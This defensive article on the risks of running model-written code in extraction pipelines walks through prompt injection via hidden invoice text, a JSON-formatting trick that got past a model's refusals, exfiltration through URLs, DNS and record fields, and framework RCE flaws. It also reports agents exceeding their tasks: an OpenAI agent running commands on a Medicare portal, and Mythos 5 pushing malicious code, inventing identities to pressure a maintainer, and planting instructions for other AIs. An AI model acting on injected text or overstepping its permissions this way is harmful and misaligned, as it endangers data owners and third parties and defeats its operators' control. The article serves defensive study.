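# Running AI-written code in data-extraction pipelines: the security risks and how to limit them

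## What an extraction pipeline does, and what changes when it runs code a model wrote

A data-extraction pipeline is software that reads documents, web pages or files and outputs structured records, such as rows in a database. Companies use these pipelines to process invoices, warranty claims, recall notices and other text or images that they need to turn into records. Older pipelines relied on hand-written rules or on models trained for a single task. Many newer ones give a large language model the document and a plain-language description of the wanted fields. Some ask the model to write a program that extracts the data, then run that program automatically. In those pipelines, text written by a stranger can influence what code runs on the company's machine.

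An extraction pipeline has five stages. Fetching brings the file in from an upload form, a mailbox or a web address. Parsing converts it into a form the next stage can use, such as plain text from a machine-readable PDF or a page image from a scan. Extraction picks out the values, validation checks them, and storage writes the finished record to a database or file. The worker is the process or machine that handles one document or batch. The host is the machine and operating system the worker runs on.

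*What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a working pipeline for US vehicle recall notices. The user gives each field a label and a plain-language description, and the application assembles these into a schema, which fixes the fields and types a record may contain. The model returns one record per document in JSON, a text format for named values, and the application converts it into a table row. Checking the record against the schema can confirm that a field contains a date, but not that the date is right, and Megahed and colleagues warn that a correctly formatted record may still hold wrong information. Four reviewers therefore compared the output for 30 notices with the source texts, and 98.6% of their 720 field ratings were "fully correct". That is a good result, but none of the notices was written to mislead a model, so it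 doesn't show how the pipeline would perform on documents that were.

In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a day as PDFs. Ten of them are hostile documents, meaning input files or pages that someone wrote to make the pipeline misbehave. The worker has to find the supplier, invoice number, date, total and bank account on each invoice. It holds two credentials, one for the storage area that contains all the PDFs and one for the database that receives the records. The senders of the hostile invoices don't need an account with the company or access to its network, because they can send a PDF as any supplier does. Even if their attack works only one time in a hundred, it will succeed about once every ten days.

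### Generating code and executing it

Generated code is code written by a model, whether or not it is ever run. Even a destructive command has no effect until an interpreter, a program that reads source code and carries out its statements, runs it. Python's built-in functions `eval` and `exec` run any string passed to them as code. *Dynamic code*, a chapter of the camera maker OpenMV's programming documentation, warns that input passed to these functions can do "anything the calling script could do".

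Code written by a model runs with the same rights as the process that runs it; the operating system doesn't give it fewer. Its reach is everything it can read, change or contact with those rights. In the invoice worker, generated code can open any stored PDF that the worker can, including other suppliers' invoices. If the database credential is in the worker's memory or settings, the code can also do whatever that credential permits. It can contact any machine that the network lets the worker contact. Egress is network traffic leaving the worker or sandbox, including name lookups (DNS), and is the usual way for data to get out once the code has read it.

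*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) describes a pipeline that tests whether models can write mechanical simulations and keeps extracting code separate from running it. The model answers in prose that contains Python. The pipeline handles this answer only as text while it extracts the Python, checks it for forbidden file writes and access to sensitive system packages, and adds lines to capture errors and solver output. It then runs the result in a separate Python process with a time limit.

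The separate process was useful there because the meshing software sometimes crashed when a model supplied impossible geometry, and the framework kept running. But surviving a crash is much easier than containing an attack. A child process normally runs under the same user account as its parent, so it can do much the same things unless someone restricts its rights.

Containing an attack requires a sandbox, an environment that restricts what running code can read, change or contact. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) describes a test setup that runs model-written Python for electricity-grid analysis. The setup has timeouts, a watchdog process and a working directory that collects file output, which can make it look like a sandbox, but it has no network isolation, list of permitted file locations or resource quotas.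 The paper says the mechanisms it does have protect the evaluation from accidents but "do not form a security boundary", and that generated Python runs with the privileges of its environment.

Remote code execution means that an outsider gets code of their choice to run on someone else's machine. An attacker ordinarily needs a software flaw to do this, such as a bug in the PDF parser. Every pipeline that opens files from strangers carries that risk, with or without a model. A pipeline that runs generated code adds a second route, because it is designed to run the code the model writes. The attacker only has to influence what that code contains. In *LLMs Writing Code?*, a post for the Cloud Security Alliance, Rempe (2025) considers it useful to let a model write code but dangerous to let it execute code, partly because broad permissions at runtime can turn one bad line into a system-wide breach.

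### Four designs

Attackers usually influence the program through prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction although it should be treated as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. If a hostile invoice succeeds in the same way, the damage it can do depends heavily on what the pipeline does with the model's output.

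| Design | What runs | What a wrong output can do | What a hostile output can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model returns values | Only code that the developers wrote | Put a false total or date into a record that passes the schema check | Put the attacker's bank account into the record, or harm a later system that treats a value as a command |
| The model writes selectors for a fixed engine | The engine, which looks up the places that the selectors name | Pick the wrong field, or none, on every invoice with that layout | Pick misleading content from the document; go further only through a feature or flaw of the engine |
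| The model writes code that a person reviews and deploys | The approved program, on every later document until someone replaces it | Misread a whole class of invoices, or contain a weakness that a later document can exploit | Use all the rights of the deployed program, if the harmful lines get past the reviewer |
| The model writes code that the worker runs at once | A new program, possibly for every document, that nobody has read | Overwrite files, exhaust memory, run without end, or return plausible wrong values | Read, change or send out anything within the worker's reach |

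Returning values is the most contained of the four, though a changed bank account on an invoice can still do harm. The values can also be a risk to the software that receives them. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in a widely used list of application risks, covers software that passes model output onward without checking it. The consequences range from hostile scripts in a browser to remote code execution on a server. For example, the supplier field might contain a fragment of a database command. If the developer pasted that value into the query text, the database may run the command. If the value is sent as a parameter, separate from the query, the database just stores an odd-looking name, which is why the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends parameterised queries in *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling*. A document can therefore cause code to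 run even in this case, but only if a developer has made a mistake.

A selector is a short expression that states where a value sits, such as "the cell to the right of the label Total". The model writes the expression, and an engine with a small, fixed set of operations carries it out. If none of those operations can open a file or contact a server, the expression can't do either. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (2025) recommends reading the model's response for its intent and mapping that onto a predefined set of permitted functions. (A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.) The advice isn't specific to selectors, and how well it applies to them depends on the engine. Some query languages can load other documents or call outside functions, which removes much of the protection if the engine allows it.

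With reviewed code, the model writes a program once, or perhaps once for each supplier's layout, and a person reads it before the worker applies it to thousands of invoices. An invoice that arrives after deployment can't rewrite the program; it can only supply data, as it would to any other software. Prompt injection is therefore possible only if a hostile invoice was among the samples the model saw while writing the program. Review is practical only if it is occasional, because reading 10,000 new programs a day at two minutes each would take more than 330 hours.

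Review is a weak point because the reviewer may miss flaws. In *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 2,700 test cases built around vague requirements, missing operational context, and conflicts between security and function. Every model averaged a vulnerability rate above 56%, and prompts that explicitly mentioned security improved results by up to 45%. The researchers chose situations that tend to produce vulnerable code, so 56% is not an estimate for extraction scripts in general. The results still suggest that a reviewer should expect accidental flaws as well as planted ones. NVIDIA also warns, in guidance on securing agents, that people who must approve one action after another may start approving without reading. This applies more to a stream of small approvals than to a single code review, but a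 company with hundreds of supplier layouts could end up with such a stream.

When a pipeline runs model-written code immediately, nobody reads the code first. In its 2025 advice, NVIDIA ranks this among the most serious and recurring problems its red team finds. The company says developers tend to start by running model output to draw a chart, then do the same for calculations, database queries and data analysis. A second NVIDIA post, *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, describes the team's test of an internal analytics workflow built on PandasAI, a library that turns questions about a dataset into Python and runs it. The team used crafted input to achieve remote code execution, even though the library first filtered the code for dangerous operations. The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2024-12366. In this demonstration, the hostile text came in through the user's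 question. In an extraction pipeline, it would come in through the document, provided the model reads the document while writing the code, and the later steps would be the same.

None of this requires an attacker. In the electricity-grid study, programs often returned the expected number, but an audit estimated that roughly one in five of those had performed a different analysis from the one requested. An invoice program could likewise produce a believable total from the wrong column. When the pipeline runs code immediately, a careless line can also delete or overwrite data, with the worker's full permissions, before anyone knows the line exists.

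Some pipelines use an agent to write the code. An agent is a model in a loop that chooses actions, such as calling tools or running code, and sees the results. It can write a program, read the error message or file listing that comes back, and use it to write a better-aimed one. This helps it handle a badly scanned invoice, but it also helps an attacker who has injected an instruction. In a 2026 report on six months of agent assessments, NVIDIA listed tools that allow arbitrary code execution among the recurring failures in the agents its team could exploit. OWASP's 2026 list, which appears in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, gives the problem its own category, "Unexpected Code Execution".

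### Why execution widens the attack surface

A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can supply input that affects what the system does. In its glossary, NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term somewhat more broadly to include the points where an attacker can extract data. If we count only entry points, the invoice pipeline's attack surface looks the same in all four designs, because the same 10,000 PDFs arrive by the same route.

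A 2011 paper, summarised in the security vendor Tenable's article *Dealing with the attack surface beyond vulnerabilities*, measured attack surface by the methods an attacker can reach, the channels that are open, and the data that can pass through them. When the model returns values, text from an invoice reaches the parser, the model, the validation step and the database insert, all of which have narrow jobs except the model. When the worker immediately runs code the model generated, the text can also reach a general-purpose interpreter, which can open more channels, including outbound ones.

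David C argues that if a system calls tools based on a model's output, the impact of prompt injection is the worst that could happen if the attacker had those tools directly. For the invoice company, the tool is Python on a machine with a storage credential and a database credential, and the senders of ten PDFs might gain control of it. The company doesn't know which ten of the 10,000 documents these are, so once the worker runs generated code, the company has to treat every document as a possible source of instructions to the interpreter.

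## How text in a document can end up running as code

Suppose one of the ten hostile invoices contains an extra sentence in white type on a white background, so a clerk who opens the PDF sees an ordinary invoice. In that sentence, the sender asks the model for a program that finds the total but also copies the other invoices in the storage area. The sentence does harm only if it reaches the model that writes the code and changes what that model writes, and the worker then runs the program. To steal data, the sender also has to get it out of the system. People at the company can interrupt this at every step, though some are much better placed to do so than others.

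### The path of one hostile invoice

A model's context is everything it receives as input for one answer, here the developer's instructions, the schema and the text of the invoice. The parser usually passes on all the text it finds in a PDF, including white type and text outside the visible page. Converting the page to an image first removes invisible text, but a model that reads images can still read an instruction in small print at the foot of the page. This step requires only that the model writing the code sees the document, and the pipeline's designer controls whether it does. If the model works from the schema and a sample invoice that the company made up, the hostile sentence never reaches it. Whoever runs the mailbox has less control, because rejecting unknown senders would also mean rejecting new suppliers.

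Next, the text has to change the program the model writes. The model receives the developer's instructions and the invoice as one stream of text. Labeling the invoice as data makes the model less likely to follow instructions in it, but it still might. If it does, the program can include the extra code and still extract the data correctly, so the record looks normal and nobody has a reason to investigate.

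Hostile text doesn't have to look dangerous. In *Anatomy of an LLM RCE*, a post for the security company CyberArk, Reiner (2024) describes an attack on an application whose model could call a calculator function. The model didn't comply with the first two attempts. Reiner then asked it to format a piece of JSON that contained the harmful expression. It did, and the application ran the expression. The developers have since fixed the flaw, and the model dates from 2024, but the attack didn't depend on persuading the model to comply with an openly harmful request.

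Text in a document can also run as code without the model following any instructions in it. For example, a model may copy a supplier's name from an invoice into the program as a fixed value. If the name contains a quotation mark and the model doesn't escape it, Python can treat the rest of the name as code. Programmers make the same mistake when they paste unescaped values into database commands.

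The model's developer can reduce the risk of a successful injection through training, and the pipeline's developer can reduce it through careful instructions. Neither can eliminate the risk, so the model's resistance to injection is the weakest defense to rely on.

For the third step, the worker has to run the program. As Reiner points out, the model only produces text, so other software has to execute it. In the invoice worker, a few lines of code might extract the Python from the model's answer and pass it to the interpreter. The developer can remove those lines, add a check before them or make them wait for a person's approval. Only removing them fully prevents this step. The calculator in Reiner's example restricted what Python could evaluate, but Reiner found a way around the restriction.

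The program now has the same access as the worker, including all the stored PDFs and whatever the database credential permits. An administrator can limit what the program can take by narrowing those permissions beforehand. The most obvious way for the program to send data out is a web request. The data can be part of the web address itself, because whoever runs the server can see which addresses are requested. OpenAI has built protections against this kind of leak into its agents, and describes the work as a continuing engineering problem because attackers keep adapting. Domain name lookups can carry data in a similar way, so blocking web traffic alone isn't enough, but the network administrator can block both.

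Stolen data could also leave through the finished record, which people may overlook. The program could write another supplier's bank details into a free-text field in the record of the attacker's own invoice. If the company then sends each supplier a confirmation that quotes the record, the attacker receives those details. A firewall wouldn't stop this, but a schema without free-text fields would make it harder. A program can also do damage without sending any data out, for example by changing bank accounts in the database or deleting the stored PDFs.

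Prompt injection requires an attacker who writes instructions and a model that acts on them. Generated code can also do harm in two other ways, which defenses aimed only at prompt injection do little to prevent. The model can write code with an accidental vulnerability that a hostile file exploits, or it can make a mistake or go beyond its task without any attacker involved.

### Hostile text steers the code

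In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues made an early systematic search for this weakness in frameworks, the libraries that developers use to connect a model to their own software. Their tool, LLMSmith, searches a framework's source code for functions that execute code, such as `exec` and `eval`. It then traces back through the chain of functions that call them until it reaches one that application developers use directly and that accepts text from outside.

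In the LangChain framework, for example, a function for asking questions about a spreadsheet file led to `exec` through three intermediate functions. A developer who uses that function might never learn that it leads to `exec`, and someone deciding whether to approve the pipeline would not find the call by searching the company's own code.

LLMSmith traces which functions call which, but it doesn't follow the data that passes between them, so the researchers checked the results by hand. In the October 2024 version of the paper, the tool found 51 call chains across 11 frameworks, including PandasAI, and the researchers could run arbitrary code through 44 of the chains. They counted 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed reading and writing arbitrary files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20. An earlier version with the same title (Liu,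 Deng and colleagues, 2023) covered only six frameworks and reported 13 vulnerabilities.

Both versions report the same result for finished applications. The team tested 51 that were open to the public and successfully attacked 17. Sixteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attack on its database. A model can invent believable output for a program that never ran, so the researchers first asked for results that a model can't work out without running code, such as a hash, a kind of fingerprint computed from a random string. They then tried simple system commands. If those failed, they added techniques for getting around the model's refusals and the application's code filters. Finally, they checked whether the server could contact an outside machine, because that determined how much control an attacker could gain.

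One in three is a high proportion, but the team had looked for applications that seemed likely to use the vulnerable frameworks, so the figure isn't an estimate for all applications that use a model. The software has also changed since. The researchers could type directly into the application and read its reply, whereas an invoice sender has to work through a PDF and may not see a reply. The path from the model's answer to the interpreter is the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues also point out that people without much security expertise can try the attack, because it only requires writing ordinary sentences.

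### Why a low success rate is not a guarantee

Developers often publish results of prompt-injection tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. The percentages mean little unless the reader knows who was attacking and how many attempts they had. An adaptive attacker looks at what failed, changes the wording and tries again, whereas a fixed list of old attacks mostly tests whether a model resists attacks its developer could already have seen.

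In a large public competition in 2025, adaptive attackers sent 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts to 22 agents in 44 scenarios modelled on real deployments. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3.3%, made an agent break its rules, for example by accessing data without authorisation or taking an illicit financial action. The success rate was low, but there were many successes because participants could keep trying. Developers have since released newer models, so the rate isn't current, and breaking a rule is not the same as running an attacker's code.

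The invoice company faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The results for ten hostile invoices a day are as follows.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in a day (10 attempts) | In 30 days (300 attempts) | In a year (3,650 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
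| 1% | 10% | 95% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 26% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% | 31% |

Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance that at least one succeeds can be higher or lower than the table shows. If all ten senders use the same trick and the model reliably resists it, sending it 300 times may achieve nothing. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than the table shows. They may be able to buy access to the same model, try hundreds of wordings in private and send only the one that worked best. The average success rate is then of little use to the company, because the company will only face the attacker's best attempt.

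Even if a model withstands 300 independent attempts, attacks could succeed as much as 1% of the time, because a model with that rate would pass that test about one time in twenty. Someone reviewing a pipeline should therefore ask how many attempts a test included, whether the attackers could adapt, and whether the test involved writing code from a document. A rate measured on a chatbot that summarises web pages may not apply to a model that writes extraction scripts.

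The table also doesn't distinguish harmless successful attacks from disastrous ones. The company might tolerate one successful attack a month if the generated code can reach only a single invoice and can't send data out. If the code can reach the whole archive and the payment database, even the risk in the bottom row is hard to accept.

### Careless code meets a hostile file

On the second route, the model writes the program the developer asked for. The program works on every normal invoice but contains a weakness, and someone later sends a file that exploits it. The model never has to see the hostile file, so keeping documents away from the model doesn't help. Reviewed programs are exposed too, because a flaw the reviewer misses will be there for every later invoice. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a survey of threats to systems that use language models, notes that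 these systems inherit the threats ordinary software already faces. Three kinds of weakness are especially relevant to programs that open files from strangers.

Unsafe deserialisation, the rebuilding of a program's data from a saved file, can give the file's sender full control. A file in Python's pickle format can name functions for Python to call while it rebuilds the data, so loading a hostile file can run the sender's commands. Some ways of loading YAML, a text format for structured data, have the same weakness. An invoice pipeline has little reason to accept pickle files, but a model asked to write a loader for "any data file a supplier attaches" may support them anyway.

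Unsafe path handling can let a sender control where a program writes files. Suppose the generated program saves each attachment under the file name the sender gave it. If that name contains steps up to a parent folder (`../`), the program may write outside the intended folder. It could then overwrite another supplier's invoice or replace a script that the worker runs later, which would give the sender remote code execution without any prompt injection. Archives such as ZIP files create the same risk when a program trusts the names inside them.

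Slow regular expressions usually cause less harm. Extraction scripts constantly use regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text such as a date or an invoice number. In many engines, including Python's standard one, a pattern with one repetition inside another can make the engine try a huge number of ways to divide up the same text. In a bad case, each extra character roughly doubles the work, so 30 characters can mean more than a billion combinations. A short line on an invoice can keep a worker process busy for hours. The sender gains no access to data, but a few such invoices could stop the whole pipeline. A time limit on each document contains this problem well.

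Recent measurements suggest that reviewers will often find careless code. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on 101 Python tasks, such as reading user-supplied files, querying databases and deserialising data, without mentioning security. The models wrote working programs for 57% and 72% of the tasks. Bandit, a scanner that looks for risky patterns in Python code without running it, flagged 90% of one model's programs and 95% of the other's.

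Those numbers overstate the danger for most pipelines. The researchers kept a task only if another model's code for it had already triggered at least one scanner finding. Both models are far smaller than the ones most companies would use, and a finding can be anything from a minor warning to an exploitable flaw. The results also depend heavily on the scanner. Semgrep, a second scanner, passed about a third of the same programs. But selection doesn't explain everything, because Bandit also passed fewer than a third of the programs the models wrote for 176 tasks that the researchers had rejected as too hard for small models.

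Like the tests by Ma and colleagues, *RiskyPy* uses tasks that tend to produce vulnerable code, so neither shows how often invoice scripts would be vulnerable. But extraction pipelines routinely open files from strangers, so their tasks are probably closer to these than to ordinary programming. Four weaknesses account for 61% of the findings in *RiskyPy*: deserialisation of untrusted data, poor input checks, injection into system commands and injection into database queries.

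### No attacker at all

The third route can cause harm even when no invoice contains an attack. The simplest cases are mistakes, such as a program that reads the wrong column or deletes the wrong folder. Data can also leak during normal work. For example, an agent trying to fix a failed extraction might print whole database records into a log that many employees can read. In a joint evaluation by the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested agents for this kind of leak on 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer support and web automation. None of the tasks included an attacker, because earlier research had mostly studied deliberate theft.

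A less familiar problem is an agent that meets an obstacle and takes unauthorised action to get past it. An example is the incident at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, OpenAI gave an agent questions about public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, adds that this internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a Medicare statistics portal.

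OpenAI later told the agency that the model had run commands on the server through the portal's public interface without logging in. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or credentials.

*Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) questions whether this was a hack. Martin examined archived copies of the portal's code and found that it directed visitors to a guest page that required no login. This could explain how the agent got in without a password. Martin also suggests that the files the agent supposedly wrote might have been chart images, which the portal created routinely. That fits less well with OpenAI's account, in which the model created a test file and then read it back. Services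 Australia also confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. When the article appeared, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, so the exact technique remained unclear.

Nobody noticed the incident at the time. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs, and notified the agency on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also look at why its own systems had not detected it.

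Martin also reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records to study agents that had probed the Australian institute, a university's digital library and the statistics site Data USA in May and June. The agents tried to inject commands and database queries and to reach files outside the permitted folders. According to Transluce, they did so during "mundane data retrieval tasks" that had nothing to do with security. The lab linked the agents to groups that others had already attributed to OpenAI, and OpenAI responded that much of the activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. Looking up a statistic is similar to looking up an invoice total, so in an extraction pipeline, too, a harmless task description is weak evidence that an agent will behave harmlessly.

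The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported a more serious case in August 2026, but under more permissive conditions. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. The institute also hadn't specifically told the agents not to deceive people or use the open internet for attacks.

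In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one in five, and the other was with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of them belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the behaviour was less widespread than the count suggests. In that effort, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

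GPT-5.6 Sol's part was smaller. OpenAI says the model made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet, with attack code on it, but the setup didn't work. AISI considered this unsanctioned because it involved real outside services and the task didn't require it.

UK AISI stresses that 10 in 122 isn't a rate for agents in ordinary use, because the conditions were unusual. But those conditions don't fully explain what the agents did. In some runs, the agent went beyond its task even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. The agents didn't have to break out of their sandbox, because the institute had given them internet access. During another internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) reports that in that case they looked for ways to gain internet access they weren't supposed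 to have.

AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation to investigate this. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models produced similar results. A developer therefore can't rely on an agent to hold back just because it can correctly describe the harm.

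The incident also connects the third route to the first. The agent at AISI tried to leave malicious instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and follow them. Some of the hostile text that reaches an extraction pipeline could therefore come from an agent that exceeded its task, with no human attacker involved.

How much of this applies to the invoice company depends on how its system is designed. A model that writes one program and never sees the result has little opportunity to escalate, although the program may still be wrong. The risk of escalation is greater with an agent that can keep trying. If the second page of an invoice is missing, the agent might search the storage area for another copy, open other suppliers' files, or use the database credential to look up what the total should be. Each of these could look like a reasonable way to finish the job, and the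 worker's permissions would allow them all.

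## Deciding whether the pipeline needs to run generated code

The surest way to keep a document from influencing the code a pipeline runs is to run no model-written code. Companies run it anyway, mainly to save money or to handle difficult documents. Once a model has written an extraction program, the program can process a million documents for almost nothing. An agent that runs code can also correctly extract data from some documents that a model gets wrong by reading alone. A pipeline built to save money reuses one program, but one built for the hardest documents usually needs new code for each document, which is much harder to secure.

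### The cost argument, from Evaporate onwards

Models process text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and vendors charge by the token. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (Kang, 2025) estimates that GPT-3, a 2020 model, performs about 350 billion operations per token, while an ordinary program can compare strings with as few as 20 instructions per token. Using a model to find the invoice number 10,000 times a day looks wasteful if a short program can find it.

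Arora, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Language Models Enable Simple Systems for Generating Structured Views* with a system called Evaporate. In its direct mode, a model reads every document and returns the values. In its code mode, the model reads a small sample (10 documents per collection in the experiments) and writes a Python function for each field. The functions then process the rest of the collection without the model.

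The team used 16 collections, including film and university websites, company emails and reviews of medical devices. Plain code mode scored 13.8 points lower than direct mode on F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of returned values that are correct with the share of correct values that the system found. More than 40% of the functions scored below 25.

The team's remedy, Evaporate-Code+, generates many functions for each field by varying the prompt and the sample documents. It runs them on up to 10 documents that the model has also read directly, and discards functions whose outputs agree too little with the model's answers. An empty result can mean that the document lacks the field or that the function missed it. If the model finds the field in a large enough share of the sample, the system assumes that the function missed it and ignores the empty result. A statistical method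 then estimates how reliable each remaining function is and combines their outputs.

This ensemble scored 66.7, 10.1 points higher than direct mode's 56.6. At 10,000 documents per collection, it also cut what the model had to read by a factor of 110 on average. (This reduction is given in documents in the abstract but in tokens in the results.) The reduction grows with the collection because writing the functions takes the same amount of work at any size.

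The accuracy gain probably doesn't carry over to an invoice pipeline. In that comparison, the system also had to decide which fields to extract, and direct mode often gave the same field different names in different documents. When the researchers fixed the fields in advance, as an invoice schema does, direct mode beat the ensemble on film websites, 84.4 to 79.5, and nearly matched it on university websites, 72.6 to 73.7.

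Evaporate has done less well in later comparisons. *Unstructured Data Analysis using LLMs* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven systems with the same small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Evaporate was the cheapest and fastest, but it was the least accurate on the two easiest collections, where most systems reached an F1 of around 85.

In *Scout*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap on six collections that included court opinions, financial filings and drug labels. Evaporate-Code+ got 29% of answers right, against 90% for their own tool, Scout. They attribute the gap to answers that don't appear word for word in the document, which a program can't copy out. That can't be the whole explanation, since on average 56% of the questions were simple lookups.

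In Scout, by contrast, an agent writes Python programs only to locate the passage likely to contain the answer, such as a table or the text around a keyword. A model then reads that passage and produces the value. Scout was about as accurate as an agent that worked through every document in full, and Lin and colleagues estimate that for 1,000 documents it costs between 61 and more than 1,000 times less. This is the strongest current version of the cost argument.

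### What a million documents cost

Lin and colleagues also estimate that reading a million financial reports of about 110,000 tokens each with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would cost about $275,000. That works out to $2.50 per million tokens, the rate used for shorter documents in the table below. The invoice length is an assumption. Real bills would be somewhat higher because vendors usually charge more for the tokens a model writes.

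| Documents | Tokens per document | One million documents at $2.50 per million tokens | At a tenth of that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long financial reports | 110,000 | $275,000 | $27,500 |
| Average of Evaporate's collections | 25,800 | $64,500 | $6,450 |
| Invoices | 2,000 (assumed) | $5,000 | $500 |

At the 2023 price of $20 per million tokens, the workload in the middle row would have cost about $516,000. Evaporate's ensemble uses about 1.9 million tokens to write its functions, regardless of the collection's size. Those tokens would cost about $5 today.

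Cheaper models therefore greatly weaken the case for generated code, at least for short documents. When prices fall, the cost ratio between the two methods stays the same, but using code saves less money. The invoice company would pay about $50 a day to have a model read all 10,000 invoices, and building and maintaining a safe place to run generated code would probably cost more than that. For an archive of a million long reports, the saving is still large enough to matter.

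Scout's advantage also depends on document length, and its published savings are relative to an expensive alternative, an agent that goes through the document again for every question. A pipeline can request all its fields in one call. At $2.50 per million tokens, reading one of the test's pipeline-safety notices (about 3,300 tokens) costs 0.8 cents. Scout spent about 4.7 cents per notice to answer the test's 12 questions. Much of that was the one-time cost of writing the programs, but even without it Scout would cost at least 0.8 cents per notice. For Treasury bulletins of 110,000 tokens, Scout is cheaper, at about 5 cents for 16 questions compared with 28 cents for one full reading. The researchers didn't test whether one call would answer all the questions as accurately, so this compares only cost.

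A company can also cut costs without running generated code. *Learning to structure data from user-generated thematic corpora* (2026) describes a method that compares small models with a large one on each field, then uses the smallest model that does well enough. Deng and colleagues tested similar model selection, which reduced costs on an easy collection but raised them on legal documents because most fields needed the larger model. Developers can also write a keyword filter that passes only relevant paragraphs to the model. In *DELM*, a toolkit for extraction with language models, Fithian and Skobelev (2025) show how to measure how many values such a filter loses as it gets cheaper.

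### The accuracy argument

Some documents require more than reading. In *ExtractBench Pro*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 100 synthetic documents with features such as diagrams, charts, private terminology and their own rules for calculating totals. They tested coding agents, which write and run programs as they work, and commercial extraction services. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5.5 extracted 61 documents without error, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra extracted 59.

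The agents' logs show that code helped because the agents could write programs to suit each document, which a developer could hardly have done before seeing it. On a scanned chart of construction work, Astra straightened the image, traced the lines, matched their ends to the chart's scales and calculated progress from where the lines crossed. On another document, it read ownership links from handwritten diagrams and used exact arithmetic to follow payments through the ownership structure.

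This accuracy is expensive. Claude Code cost 41 cents a page and Codex 95 cents, so a million one-page documents would cost about $410,000 or $950,000. Generated code makes extraction more expensive here because the agent studies each document and writes new programs for it. But two of the cheapest systems, which cost about a cent a page, extracted none of the 100 documents perfectly.

It's not clear how often a company needs to run generated code. The researchers chose documents that few of their trial systems could extract perfectly, and they ran each system once. They also work for LlamaIndex, which sells one of the services in the test. That service extracted 56 documents perfectly at 37 cents a page. On the 12 documents that required totals under special conditions, another company's service and Astra each got eight right, while Opus 5.5 got four, so being able to run code isn't enough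 by itself. A commercial service may also run generated code on its own machines, so a buyer should ask whether it does.

On more ordinary documents, the coding agents had no lead. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark from the same company, covers 370 business documents, many of them real. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 93.6% at 28 cents a page, and the company's own service scored 95.6% at 8 cents. An invoice with a printed total is much more like these documents than like a hand-drawn ownership chart.

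### Values that must fit a schema

The safest alternative is for the model to return only values. Fithian and Skobelev note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all let developers supply a schema and reliably get output in that format. One way to enforce a schema is to block, at each step, any token that would break the format. If a field accepts only a number, the model can't put a sentence or a line of Python there.

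This method handles values that the model has to infer, which many extraction programs fail to extract. It does worse on long lists, where models often stop early. In *ExtractBench*, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. Developers can split a long document and have ordinary code join the results, but a split can separate a value from the heading or footnote that explains it.

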